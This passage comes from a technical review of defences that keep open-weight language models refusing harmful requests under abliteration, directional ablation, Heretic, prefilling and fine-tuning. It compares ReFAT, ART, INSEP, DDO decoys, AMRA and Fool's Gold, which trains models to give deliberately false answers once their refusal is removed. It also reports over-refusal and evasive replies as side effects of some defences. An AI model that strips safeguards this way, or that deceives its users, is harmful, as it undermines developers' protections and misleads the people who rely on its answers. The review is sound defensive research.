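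Ordinary training hardly protected Llama, so its benefit came from the ablation rather than from training on more refusals. The side effects were small. MMLU scores changed by less than one percentage point. Mistral answered 88.4% of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, down from 92.4%, and the other two models' rates barely changed.

ReFAT also takes little compute. It ran the model 1.5 times for every run in ordinary training, compared with 2,566 times for R2D2, which searches for new attack text throughout training.

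GCG's automated search still succeeded on 13.3% of requests to the ReFAT version of Llama, about half the original rate. Several of the successful prompts made the model answer in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues had measured the refusal direction with ordinary English prompts, and suggest using more varied ones.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, also ablate the direction during training, but at randomly chosen layers and tokens, so the model has to recover from many different partial attacks. Their method, DeepRefusal, selects each layer with probability *p*, and then each token within a selected layer with probability *p*. An activation therefore loses its component along the direction with probability *p*², or a quarter of the time if *p* is 0.5.

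Unlike ReFAT, DeepRefusal measures the direction only once, before training starts. Xie and colleagues tried updating it during training, but the updated direction was unstable and often failed to control refusal.

DeepRefusal also trains against prefilling, an attack in which someone writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. In many models, the first few words determine whether the answer is a refusal, so the model tends to keep helping once those words comply with the request. DeepRefusal starts answers with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text during training and teaches the model to switch to a refusal.

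Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal reduced attack success rates by about 95% across four model families and six attacks. They did not test fine-tuning, which they consider out of scope.

### Simulating the edit, and lengthening the refusal

ReFAT and DeepRefusal alter activations during training, but someone who distributes an uncensored model normally edits its weights. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that abliteration could defeat safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning, such as TAR and SEAM. In response, they developed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates the weight edit directly.

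At each training step, ART measures a refusal direction at every layer. For each layer, it makes a temporary copy of the model with that direction removed from the layer's weights. It keeps the copy that is most likely to give harmful answers, works out how to change that copy's weights to make those answers less likely, and applies the same change to the real model. A second part of the loss keeps the real model refusing harmful requests.

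ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% on Gemma 3 1B, and from 99% to 65% on Llama 3.1 8B. These rates are high partly because the attacker had many attempts. On the Llama model, the researchers tried 96 versions of abliteration and counted a request as a success if any of the resulting models complied with it.

ART made Gemma refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. Its protection also didn't extend to fine-tuning, which succeeded 76.6% of the time on the original Llama model and 76.8% after ART. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a defence has to remove harmful knowledge, because some other simple attack will extract whatever remains.

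Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, change the example refusals used in training and don't use the refusal direction. They argue that ordinary safety training confines refusal to an isolated part of the model's processing, which makes it easy to remove. Their extended refusals spread the refusal signal over many tokens of the answer.

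Abliteration reduced the refusal rate of the ordinary Llama 2 7B from 100% to about 20%. According to Young, models trained on extended refusals lost at most 10% of their refusals, while ordinary models lost 70–80%. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested three models, the largest with 7 billion parameters.

These main results cannot be compared with one another because each group chose its own models, prompts and judge. Each group also tested its defence against only one way of removing refusal from a model's internals, although attackers have several.

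### Making harmful and harmless activations overlap

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, object that after a model is trained to refuse without one direction, harmful and harmless prompts still produce clearly different activations. An attacker can therefore measure a new direction with other prompts, at another layer or at another token. INSEP, developed at JPMorgan Chase, trains the model so that the two sets of activations overlap along the direction an attacker would measure.

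The researchers project each activation onto the difference in means, which gives one number per prompt. They then calculate how well those numbers separate the two kinds of prompt:

separability = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

If the means are 4 apart and both variances are 1, the separability is 16 / 2 = 8, and the two groups hardly overlap. If the means are only 0.5 apart, the separability is 0.25 / 2 = 0.125, and the groups mostly overlap. Dividing by the variances prevents the model from lowering the score by shrinking its activations. If every activation becomes ten times smaller, the gap of 4 becomes 0.4 and the variances become 0.01, so the separability is 0.16 / 0.02, which is still 8.

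A model could reach a low separability by losing the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but then it couldn't refuse the right ones. INSEP therefore minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

loss = *w*₁ × (separability / starting separability) + *w*₂ × refusal loss + *w*₃ × answer loss + *w*₄ × prefilling loss

The refusal loss keeps the model's refusals close to those it gave before training, and the answer loss does the same for its answers to harmless requests. The prefilling loss trains the model to refuse even when its answer already starts with agreement.

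Each training step concentrates on the prompts that are still easiest to separate. From 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, the software picks the 64 of each that put the two groups furthest apart relative to their spread. The search is quick because each prompt is now represented by a single number, and the best 64 in each group are always consecutive when the numbers are sorted. Each group has about 10³⁷ possible sets of 64 prompts, but only 65 of them are consecutive, so the software has just 65 × 65 = 4,225 pairs to check.

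In Llama 3.2 1B, the training shrank the gap between the means at one middle layer from 2.13 to 0.09 and increased the standard deviation within each group from 0.39 to 1.33. The separability therefore fell from about 15 to almost zero. The chance that a random harmful prompt lay further along the direction than a random harmless one fell from 99.9% to 58%, not far from the 50% expected if the direction didn't distinguish them at all.

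Brugere and colleagues could still separate the groups almost perfectly along a different direction, chosen to account for how the activations vary. They tried removing that direction as an attack and scored the answers with a StrongREJECT classifier, which rates harm from 0 to 1. On the original model, removing it gave a harm score of 0.395, compared with 0.540 for removing the usual difference in means. On the INSEP model, both edits failed, with scores of 0.036 and 0.032 respectively.

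The other direction already separated the prompts at the first layer of the original model, so it probably reflects what the prompts are about rather than the decision to refuse. These tests rule out two possible locations for the INSEP model's refusal mechanism, but they don't show where it is.

### A benchmark of seven defences

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the six were ReFAT, ART and AMRA (which disguises the refusal direction). The other three, representation rerouting, latent adversarial training and Booster, make safety training more robust in general. They did not include DeepRefusal or extended refusals in the comparison.

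Four of the five attacks edit the weights. The simplest removes the difference-in-means direction, and a second also corrects for the average harmless activation. A third uses the method of Piras and colleagues to remove several directions found with self-organising maps, and the fourth is Heretic. The fifth attack, prefilling, doesn't change the weights. The researchers trained each defence three times on each model and repeated three of the weight edits with different samples of prompts.

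The table below gives harm scores for Qwen 2.5 7B, where lower is safer. The last column is a composite score for safety and usefulness, where higher is better. The table omits AMRA.

| Defence | Difference in means | With correction | Several directions | Heretic | Prefilling | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.171 | 0.022 | 0.864 |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.374 | 0.321 | 0.598 | 0.302 | 0.607 |
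| Booster | 0.432 | 0.171 | 0.335 | 0.770 | 0.200 | 0.551 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.608 | 0.109 | 0.192 | 0.862 | 0.002 | 0.517 |
| None | 0.801 | 0.576 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.101 | 0.471 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.797 | 0.582 | 0.198 | 0.909 | 0.098 | 0.459 |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.769 | 0.604 | 0.847 | 0.528 | 0.291 |

Latent adversarial training almost completely stopped prefilling but did nothing against Heretic. ART worked well against the simplest edit but much less well against Heretic. Testing only one attack could therefore have made either defence look excellent or useless.

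### Why a broken model can look safe

A model that produces gibberish or refuses every request gets an excellent harm score. The composite is meant to penalise such models:

composite = (1 − average harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and 1 − over-refusal) × (share of MMLU score kept)

Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. The share of the MMLU score can't exceed 1, so a defence gets no credit for improving the MMLU score. Taking the lowest of the three middle measures prevents fluent answers from making up for constant refusals.

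On Qwen 2.5 7B, INSEP's average harm was 0.075, its lowest middle measure was 0.936, and it kept its full MMLU score. Its composite score is therefore about (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1, or 0.87.

Latent adversarial training gave Llama 3.2 1B an average harm score of 0.003, the lowest of any defence on that model. But the model refused over 86% of harmless requests and kept only 66% of its original MMLU score. Its composite score was 0.997 × 0.132 × 0.66 ≈ 0.09, below the undefended model's 0.376.

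ART damaged the same model in a less obvious way. In a sample of 500 harmful prompts, the model dodged at least 163, typically by saying it didn't understand the request but was happy to help. A keyword search counts such replies as compliance. To find out whether the model was about to comply, the researchers either asked it to continue or repeated the request. None of the 163 follow-up answers was harmful, and 159 repeated the earlier reply. The model was safe on these prompts because it had stopped answering sensibly. It gave similar replies to some harmless questions.

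### ReFAT's poor results

ReFAT scored below the undefended version on five of the eight models, and its average composite score was 0.391, compared with 0.469 for no defence. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Yu and colleagues, in which ReFAT cut the success of ablation by at least 75% on every model.

The benchmark used different models, prompts and training data. ReFAT also had no public code, so Brugere and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper, and their version may be weaker than the original. One sign of this is that their version raised harm under prefilling from 0.101 to 0.528 on Qwen 2.5 7B, although prefilling doesn't require removing any direction. The retraining may have weakened the model's safety in general, as fine-tuning on harmless data can.

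A poor choice of settings doesn't seem to fully explain ReFAT's poor result. The researchers trained 100 versions of ReFAT on this Qwen model with different settings, and the best scored 0.398, still below the undefended model. Until someone repeats the original experiment with the original training data, it will be unclear whether ReFAT fails on newer models or only this version of it does.

### How much of INSEP's lead is real

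INSEP had the highest composite score on all eight models, averaging 0.799, compared with 0.563 for representation rerouting and 0.556 for ART. However, the same people designed INSEP and the benchmark, and several of their choices could have favoured their own method. No independent group has confirmed the ranking.

For example, they ran the other defences mostly with published settings but chose INSEP's training data by comparing options on Llama 3.2 1B, one of the eight test models. To make the comparison fairer, they gave five of the methods the same search over settings on Qwen 2.5 7B. With the best settings found, representation rerouting scored 0.763, up from 0.459, and ART scored 0.730, up from 0.607. INSEP still scored higher with its ordinary settings, at 0.864, but the gap was much smaller than in the main results.

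Unlike most of the other methods, INSEP also trains specifically against prefilling, one of the five attacks. With prefilling excluded, INSEP still had the highest average, at 0.789, and ART was next at 0.540, although ART moved slightly ahead on Mistral 7B.

The overlap in activations does not explain all of INSEP's protection. When Brugere and colleagues retrained INSEP on Qwen 2.5 7B without the separability term and with randomly chosen prompts, it scored 0.692, compared with 0.878 for the full method retrained alongside it and 0.471 for no defence. About half of the improvement therefore came from the other parts of the training, which any developer could add to another defence.

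The overlap mattered most against edits to the weights. Without it, the harm score after removal of the difference in means was 0.430 instead of 0.052. These figures support the basic idea, but they vary between training runs. Under Heretic, the full method scored 0.171 for harm in the main comparison and 0.076 when the researchers retrained it for this test.

INSEP worked less well on some models. On Mistral 7B, harm scores ranged from 0.231 to 0.373 across the five attacks, so the model still produced a good deal of harmful content. With INSEP, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, refused about 22% of harmless requests in the over-refusal tests, roughly double its original rate.

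### Attackers who adapt

Most of the attacks in the benchmark measured the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt, as is standard. An attacker who knew about INSEP would measure it at a different token. When Brugere and colleagues let the attacker choose among the last five tokens, the worst harm score on Llama 3.2 1B was 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Training INSEP to create overlap at all five positions lowered the worst score to 0.133, but took 500 steps instead of 150.

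Changing the prompts helped the attacker less. The main attacks and INSEP's training used prompts from largely the same collections, which could have made the defence look better than it was. With prompts from a separate collection, the two groups of activations became somewhat easier to tell apart, but removing the resulting direction still gave a harm score of only 0.033.

The researchers did not test an attacker who uses optimisation, as Wollschläger and colleagues do, to search for a new direction in the defended model. Such a search doesn't depend on a gap between the average activations, and INSEP is designed to close only that gap. The search might succeed if a single direction still controls refusal in an INSEP model, but the number of directions refusal occupies is disputed.

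INSEP may not protect against Heretic's newer method, ARA. The version of Heretic in the benchmark builds its edits from the difference in means, which INSEP removes. ARA needs no direction, so it could still act on the other differences between harmful and harmless activations that INSEP leaves in place. It is not known whether closing those differences would stop the model refusing. The failed attempt to remove the other separating direction is a reason for some optimism, but that edit was much simpler than ARA's.

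Fine-tuning is the clearest weakness. Brugere and colleagues left it out of the main benchmark, partly because it defeated every defence about equally and so couldn't be used to rank them. In a small test on Llama 3.2 1B, with 100 steps of training on harmful examples, the harm score was 0.717 for INSEP and 0.727 for the undefended model, so INSEP gave essentially no protection. The other defences scored between 0.705 and 0.790, so none did much better. For a developer about to release a model, the failure of every defence against fine-tuning matters more than how they rank on the benchmark.

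Combining defences may help a little. When Kuo and colleagues added ART to TAR on Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning succeeded 43.0% of the time, down from 76.6% on the original model, and abliteration succeeded 67.0% of the time, down from 99.0%. An attacker who can choose between the two methods could still use abliteration, the more successful one.

Fine-tuning away a model's refusals already cost only a few dollars in 2024, so even a perfect defence against directional ablation would do little to stop an informed attacker. Such a defence would be a bigger obstacle for someone who depends on an automatic tool, at least until someone else uploads a fine-tuned copy.

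## Decoys that mislead the attacker's measurement

Directional ablation works only if the attacker removes the right direction. Most defences designed against it train a model to refuse without that direction. Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), which Muhamed and colleagues published in September 2026, instead leaves the refusal mechanism in place and distorts the attacker's measurement of it. The attacker then removes a direction that has little to do with refusal, and the model keeps refusing.

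### How a decoy swamps the refusal signal

Each layer of a model contains thousands of neurons, small units that compute a number from the residual stream and add a vector to the stream in proportion to it. DDO rewrites a few neurons that contribute little to the model's normal work. Each rewritten neuron measures *a*, the distance the activation extends along the refusal direction, and adds a decoy at right angles to that direction. When *a* is large and positive,

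decoy ≈ *c* × *a*² × *u*

Here *u* is the decoy's direction and *c* sets its strength. When *a* is negative, the neuron adds almost nothing. Otherwise the decoy grows with the square of *a*, so a prompt with three times the refusal signal gets a decoy nine times as large. Harmful prompts therefore get much larger decoys than harmless ones.

Suppose refusal lies along the first axis and the decoy along the second. The harmful and harmless averages differ by 3 along the first axis and by 12 along the second, so the attacker's difference in means is (3, 12). Its length is √(3² + 12²) = √153, or about 12.4, and dividing by this gives the direction (0.24, 0.97). The overlap with the true refusal direction, (1, 0), is 3/√153, or about 0.24. Removing the attacker's direction from a refusal signal of 1 gives

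(1, 0) − 0.24 × (0.24, 0.97) ≈ (0.94, −0.24)

The attack has removed only about 6% of the refusal signal.

Muhamed and colleagues prove a general upper limit on the overlap. For a single decoy at right angles to refusal, this limit is the refusal contrast divided by the decoy contrast minus everything else in the measurement. In the example, it is 3 / (12 − 3), or about 0.33.

### What the example leaves out

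The example considers the refusal signal alone, but a real harmful prompt also produces the decoy. The average harmful activation differs from the harmless one by (3, 12), and ablating that direction removes the whole difference, including the 3 that comes from the refusal signal. The defence can therefore work only if some of the refusal signal reaches the rest of the model without its matching decoy.

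This could happen if an early layer adds the decoy and a later layer adds the refusal signal. The stream still carries the decoy at the later layer, so the attacker measures (3, 12) there. But the attack edits every layer, and the early edit removes the decoy. The later layer then adds the refusal signal, (3, 0), and the later edit removes only 6% of it, leaving about 2.8.

Some of the results fit this explanation. In one test on Qwen3 8B, ablation succeeded 80% of the time when the decoys were in the layers that control refusal, and 35% when they were in earlier layers.

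A large decoy at right angles to refusal isn't enough by itself. With random decoy directions, ablation still succeeded 72.3% of the time on Llama 3 8B. DDO therefore repeatedly simulates the attack and adjusts the decoys to minimise how much the attack changes the model's output, which cut the success rate to 1.8%. The proof doesn't cover this drop, because it limits the overlap between two directions, not the number of harmful requests a model answers. To link them, Muhamed and colleagues have to assume that compliance rises at most in proportion to the overlap.

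### Results on Llama 3 8B

The table below compares two versions of DDO with three defences that retrain the model. RepBend reshapes a model's activations on harmful content. The first three columns of figures give attack success rates. The third shows the highest rate reached in any round when the attacker measures and removes a new direction up to eight times. A different set of judges scored that column, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

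| Defence | Standard ablation | Heretic | Repeated measurement | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | 73% | 94.8% |
| DDO, one decoy signal | 1.8% | 18.0% | not reported | 91.6% |
| DDO, eight decoy signals | 0.1% | 22.7% | 65% | 94.0% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| Representation rerouting | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |

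DDO did about as well as the retrained models against standard ablation, and it kept the attack's success rate at 8% or lower on five other model families. One run takes about two minutes on a single GPU, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the other defences, though all of them need several runs to find good settings. A company that hosts hundreds of altered versions of a model could apply DDO to all of them, whereas retraining each one would be expensive.

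RepBend resisted Heretic much better than DDO did. Muhamed and colleagues suggest this is because retraining spreads refusal across many weights, while DDO makes only a few edits, which an attack on the weights can undo more easily. The version of Heretic they tested estimates directions and removes them, so a decoy may do less against Heretic's later method, ARA, which doesn't estimate directions.

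ReFAT performed poorly in the benchmark by Brugere and colleagues, who had to rebuild it without public code. Muhamed and colleagues used a published copy of Llama 3 8B trained with ReFAT, and it did resist standard ablation. However, it refused many safe prompts, and its answers after one round of ablation scored only 2.5 out of 10 for quality, so some of its apparent safety may have come from the model being broken.

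### Attackers who measure again

An attacker whose first edit fails can measure the difference in means again on the edited model and remove the new direction too. Once the first edit has removed a decoy, the next measurement may pick up more of the refusal signal. Against DDO with eight decoy signals, the attack's success rate rose from 0% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. The highest rate against the undefended model was 73%, so the defence made only a modest difference against a persistent attacker. A separately tuned version of DDO allowed a higher rate, 75%.

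Repeating the measurement against DDO takes an informed attacker about two minutes per round, or about ten minutes for five rounds, and each extra edit damages the model. The defended model's conversation quality score fell from 7.67 to 6.17 out of 10 by the fifth round. On the undefended model, one round was enough to reach 73%, and the score fell only from 7.89 to 7.47.

Using several different decoy signals helps against an attacker who removes several directions at once, but it weakens each signal. If the total strength *B*, measured as the square root of the sum of the signals' squared strengths, is fixed, then *k* equally strong signals each have strength *B*/√*k*. Each of four signals is therefore half as strong as a single signal would be. In a test on Llama 3 8B, going from one signal to four raised the success rate of attacks that remove one direction from 10% to 27%, and lowered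 the success rate of attacks that remove 16 directions from 5% to 2%.

Collecting more prompts doesn't help the attacker much. When Muhamed and colleagues increased the number of prompts of each kind from 32 to 1,024, the success rate stayed between 6% and 12%. More prompts reduce random error, but not the error caused by the decoy, which shifts every measurement in the same way.

An attacker could also try to undo the defence by finding the rewritten neurons, which should stand out because they respond to the refusal direction. This requires an accurate estimate of that direction. In several of the layers tested, the attacker's estimate was almost at right angles to the true direction, and the rewritten neurons looked much like ordinary ones. Attempts to undo the defence this way restored only part of the attack's success.

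All these tests assume an attacker who doesn't fine-tune the model and doesn't have the original checkpoint. Cheap fine-tuning bypasses the decoy, and someone with the original checkpoint can attack that instead. DDO therefore can't protect a model whose unprotected weights are already public, as Llama 3's are.

### Replacing refusal with an alias

AMRA (Truong, 2026, *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*), published a month before DDO, replaces the refusal signal instead of drowning it out. It edits the parts of the model that write to the residual stream so that they write a small random vector, the alias, in place of the refusal signal. It also edits the parts that read the stream so that they respond to the alias as they used to respond to the refusal signal.

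Suppose a layer's activations have three numbers, the first of which represents refusal, and a harmful prompt would normally produce (4, 3, 0). AMRA might change this to (0, 3, 0.4) and adjust later layers to respond to 0.4 in the third position as they would have responded to 4 in the first.

Making the signal small hides it only if other differences between harmful and harmless prompts mask it, because the attacker divides the difference in means by its length. If refusal were the only difference, the attacker would find the alias exactly. If the prompts also differ by 1 along the second number, AMRA changes the difference in means from (4, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0.4), and its overlap with the signal that carries refusal falls from 0.97 to 0.37.

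Truong reports results as a refusal score, which is higher when the model leans more towards refusing. After abliteration, Llama 3 8B scored 7.8 with AMRA and 5.7 without it, compared with 10.0 for the unattacked original. On Gemma 2 9B, AMRA raised the score after abliteration from −16.0 to −1.3, still far below the original's 7.1. It is hard to tell from these scores how many harmful requests the models would answer. AMRA also reduced Gemma's accuracy on grade-school maths from 56.2% to 33.6%, though Llama lost only 1.4 points.

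In Brugere and colleagues' benchmark of seven defences, AMRA had the lowest harm scores on Qwen 2.5 7B, between 0.041 and 0.064, under all four attacks that edit weights. But only 54% of its answers were well-formed text, and its MMLU score fell from 78.2% to 66.3%. One AMRA model responded to a harmless question about making a replica document for a prank with a garbled document header.

AMRA's composite score for safety and usefulness averaged 0.378 on the seven models for which the benchmark has a result, compared with 0.448 for the undefended versions. AMRA beat the undefended version on three of the seven, and its score on Qwen varied widely between training runs. Truong chose settings separately for each model, while the benchmark used the published defaults, so careful tuning might reduce the damage.

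Brugere and colleagues also mention Bait-and-Recover, a 2026 defence by Gao, Xie and colleagues that poisons a model's internal refusal signals to protect the model against weight edits. Like DDO, it appeared too late for the benchmark, so the two have not been compared under the same attacks.

### Letting the attacker have false answers

Refusal training makes a model less likely to comply. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, August 2026) assumes that attackers will remove refusal, and instead makes the answers they then get less likely to be correct.

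Like ReFAT, Fool's Gold ablates the refusal direction during training, but it trains the ablated model to give fluent, confident answers to harmful requests with a critical detail wrong, such as a quantity or the order of the steps. Other parts of the training keep the model's refusals and harmless answers close to the original's when the direction is intact. A second stage attacks the current model, samples its answers, and trains it to prefer those that an automatic judge rates as unworkable.

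Russinovich tested this conditional training on Qwen3 14B with a harmless marker phrase. After training with simulated attacks, the model's probability of opening its answer with the marker rose from 0.5% in normal use to 99.98% after a real attack. With ordinary training on the same phrase, the probability fell from 78.3% before the attack to 0.1% after it, so it is the simulation that ties the behaviour to the attacked state.

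The main tests covered chemical and biological hazards on eight models. GPT-4.1 checked the critical details of each answer for a fatal flaw, meaning an error that would make the procedure fail. After the attack, 51% to 90% of answers from seven of the defended models had a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than from the undefended versions. For the eighth model, Qwen3.5 9B, only 20% of answers had one.

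The usual tests of attack success would count these answers as successes. According to Russinovich, a classifier that checks only compliance would rate attacks on the defended models as almost 100% successful. The answers could mislead an attacker in the same way. When Russinovich removed the defended Qwen3 14B's refusals by rewarding it for compliance, instead of by ablation, more than half of its answers still had fatal flaws. The training rewarded confident answers whether or not they were true.

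GPT-4.1's judgements probably exaggerate the benefit. In a blinded check, an expert confirmed 85.7% of the fatal flaws it had found, but also found fatal flaws in 40.4% of the answers it had passed. If those error rates hold for every model, the corrected rate is

0.857 × (share marked flawed) + 0.404 × (share passed)

For Qwen3 14B, this changes the defended rate from 89.9% to about 81% and the undefended rate from 18.6% to about 49%. The difference shrinks from 71 percentage points to 32, which is still substantial but depends on one expert's judgement of about 100 usable examples.

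### Recovering the correct answers

An attacker can ask the same question many times and take a majority vote on each detail of the answers. This works if the correct value keeps recurring while the wrong ones vary, so it fails if the model often repeats the same wrong value. Russinovich tested voting over 64 answers to each of 24 requests.

| Model after refusal removal | Fatal flaws, undefended | Fatal flaws, Fool's Gold | Complete procedures recovered by voting |
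|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 18.6% | 89.9% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.8% | 85.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 13.0% | 50.8% | 62.5% |

On Qwen3.5 27B, voting largely defeated the defence. Voting worked much less well on Qwen3 14B, which often repeated the same false details. In a larger test on that model, an attacker who trusted only clear majorities would have accepted 15 of 74 procedures, and ten of those 15 contained a false critical detail. Even an attacker able to check every proposed detail would have recovered a complete procedure for only 41.7% of requests, because some correct details appeared in none of the 64 answers.

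Other sources of information weaken the defence more. Russinovich took a public uncensored model's answers to 100 harmful requests and fine-tuned the attacked Qwen3 14B, which is from a different model family, on them without checking whether they were true. The fatal-flaw rate fell from 83.4% to 29.5%, and the share of critical details that were correct rose from 16.3% to 38.0%. An undefended model with the same fine-tuning reached 37.9% correct, so the attacker mostly got what the other model's answers contained. Fine-tuning on deliberately false answers did not repair the attacked model's answers.

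Fool's Gold is therefore most useful for a model that knows more than any unprotected one the attacker can get. The defended version also has to be released first, since a public copy of the original would make the defence pointless. Jailbreak prompts don't trigger the defence, because they leave the refusal direction in the weights. Jailbroken answers from the defended Qwen3 14B were fatally flawed about as often as those from the original.

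### The problem of deliberate falsehood

A falsified recipe can still be dangerous, because someone who follows it may cause an accident that the correct version would have avoided. In a check of 448 answers, 6.9% of those from defended models could increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Training could try to screen out such errors, but that would require judging the danger of procedures that nobody should test.

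False answers would also reach people who mean no harm, such as users who don't know that someone has altered their copy. A safety researcher who removed a defended model's refusal in order to test it could conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability when it is only giving false answers. The effect on harmless laboratory questions was small for most models, but gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong answers about 5 percentage points more often even before any attack.

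Russinovich has not released a defended model. He says any release should carry a notice that altered copies may confidently state falsehoods. The notice would help honest users only if they saw it, and people who repackage models could leave it out. Russinovich also acknowledges that the same training could hide other misleading behaviour in a model.

### Whether secrecy does the work

Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a secret key. Muhamed and colleagues follow this principle, so the attacker in their tests knows that the developer used DDO. The results suggest that hiding this would give little protection. Against DDO with eight decoy signals, one round of measurement failed completely, but repeating it worked 65% of the time. An attacker who suspected that the first measurement was wrong could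 repeat it without knowing about DDO.

The closest thing to a key in DDO, AMRA and Fool's Gold is the original set of weights, which the developer must keep private. These weights make a poor key because, if they leak, the developer can't protect copies of the model that people have already downloaded, whereas a developer can replace a leaked cryptographic key. The attacker may not even need the original weights, because the downloaded file contains everything the model uses to refuse. AMRA's random aliases look more like a key, but the weights that interpret them are in the same file.

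Publicity affects Fool's Gold differently. Attackers who don't know about it may act on a false answer, which could cause accidents. Once they know, they can no longer trust any single answer, though they can sample more answers or look for another source. Announcing the defence therefore makes the deception less effective but could deter attackers who have no easy way to check the model's answers.

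## Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

The defences covered so far try to keep a model refusing, or to spoil its answers once it stops. Defenders would have another option if the model still internally marked a request as harmful after refusal had failed. Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represented refusal or harm, and several later studies assumed that the two were the same. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, at different points in the prompt.

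### Two places to look

Zhao and colleagues studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. In each model, they compared the activation at the last token of the user's request with the activation at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer starts. Both activations can carry information about the whole request, because no part of it comes after either token. Arditi and colleagues had looked only at the template tokens.

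When the researchers deleted the template markers that follow the request, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama 3, and from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2. The requests hadn't changed, so part of the refusal seems to form while the model processes the markers.

### The four groups

If a model refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one, harmfulness and refusal would always occur together, and nobody could tell which of them a difference in its activations reflected. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the model's mistakes. They sorted requests into four groups: harmful and refused, harmful and accepted, harmless and accepted, and harmless and refused. Llama 3, for example, refused a harmless request to explain the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company.

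The two groups in which the model behaved correctly served as reference points. For each request in the other two groups, the researchers measured which reference point its activation *h* was closer to:

score = cos(*h*, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(*h*, average for accepted harmless requests)

Here cos is cosine similarity. Suppose the two averages are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the activation is (0.8, 0.6). The score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is positive, so the activation belongs with the refused harmful requests.

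The table shows where the mistakes fell on average.

| Group | Closest reference group at the end of the request | Closest reference group at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused, while those at the end of the template grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens, but only activations at the last token of the request grouped both accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones by harmfulness in all three models.

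The choice of prompts may have made the separation look clearer than it is. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, the set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and the harmless reference group also included XSTest prompts. Some of the similarity between the two groups could therefore come from a shared writing style.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) found the same separation with a different method in a larger study, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They tested 15 models and compared them in pairs, using prompts that one model refused and the other answered. For each model in a pair, they measured how often its score was higher for a prompt it had refused than for one it had answered. They then added the two rates and subtracted 1. If both models had identical scores, a rate of 0.7 for one would mean 0.3 for the other, and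 the result would be 0. The result is positive only if each model's score follows its own refusals.

The median result was 0.04 at the end of the request, so the score was little help in predicting which model would refuse. The median was 0.23 at the end of the template. For comparison, each model's own probability of opening with a refusal word gave 0.45.

### Steering along the two directions

Zhao and colleagues define the harmfulness direction as the difference in means at the last token of the request. They compute the refusal direction at the last token of the template, from refused and accepted requests. On Llama 2, the two directions have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

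Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests can make a model refuse them. At the best setting on Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%. On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. The researchers suggest that a model may use the harmfulness signal when it forms a refusal, but that this signal is sometimes not enough on its own.

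Since both directions can cause refusal, this test can't show that they do different things. The reply inversion task separates them by reversing the meaning of a negative answer. After each request, the researchers asked whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". A harmless request should now get "No", which resembles a refusal, and a harmful one should get "Certainly", which resembles agreement.

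| Request | Steering | Usual effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Towards harmfulness | Changes to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | Stays "No" |
| Harmless | Away from refusal | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Away from harmfulness | Changes to "No" |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | Stays "Certainly" |

Moving a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer about whether the request is harmful, while moving it along the refusal direction mostly produces a "no", meaning that the request is safe.

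The fourth row is the strongest evidence about the refusal direction. If that direction represented harm, moving a harmless request away from it should make "No" even more likely, but the answer moved towards "Certainly". The third and seventh rows are weaker evidence because steering towards refusal could also raise the harmfulness signal, and the push towards negative words would hide that increase.

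The researchers added the harmfulness vector only to the tokens before the question. The refusal vector had almost no effect there, so they added it to every input token, including those in the template. They also had to word the question differently for different models, because these small models sometimes responded to the original request instead of answering the question.

### Whether jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal intact

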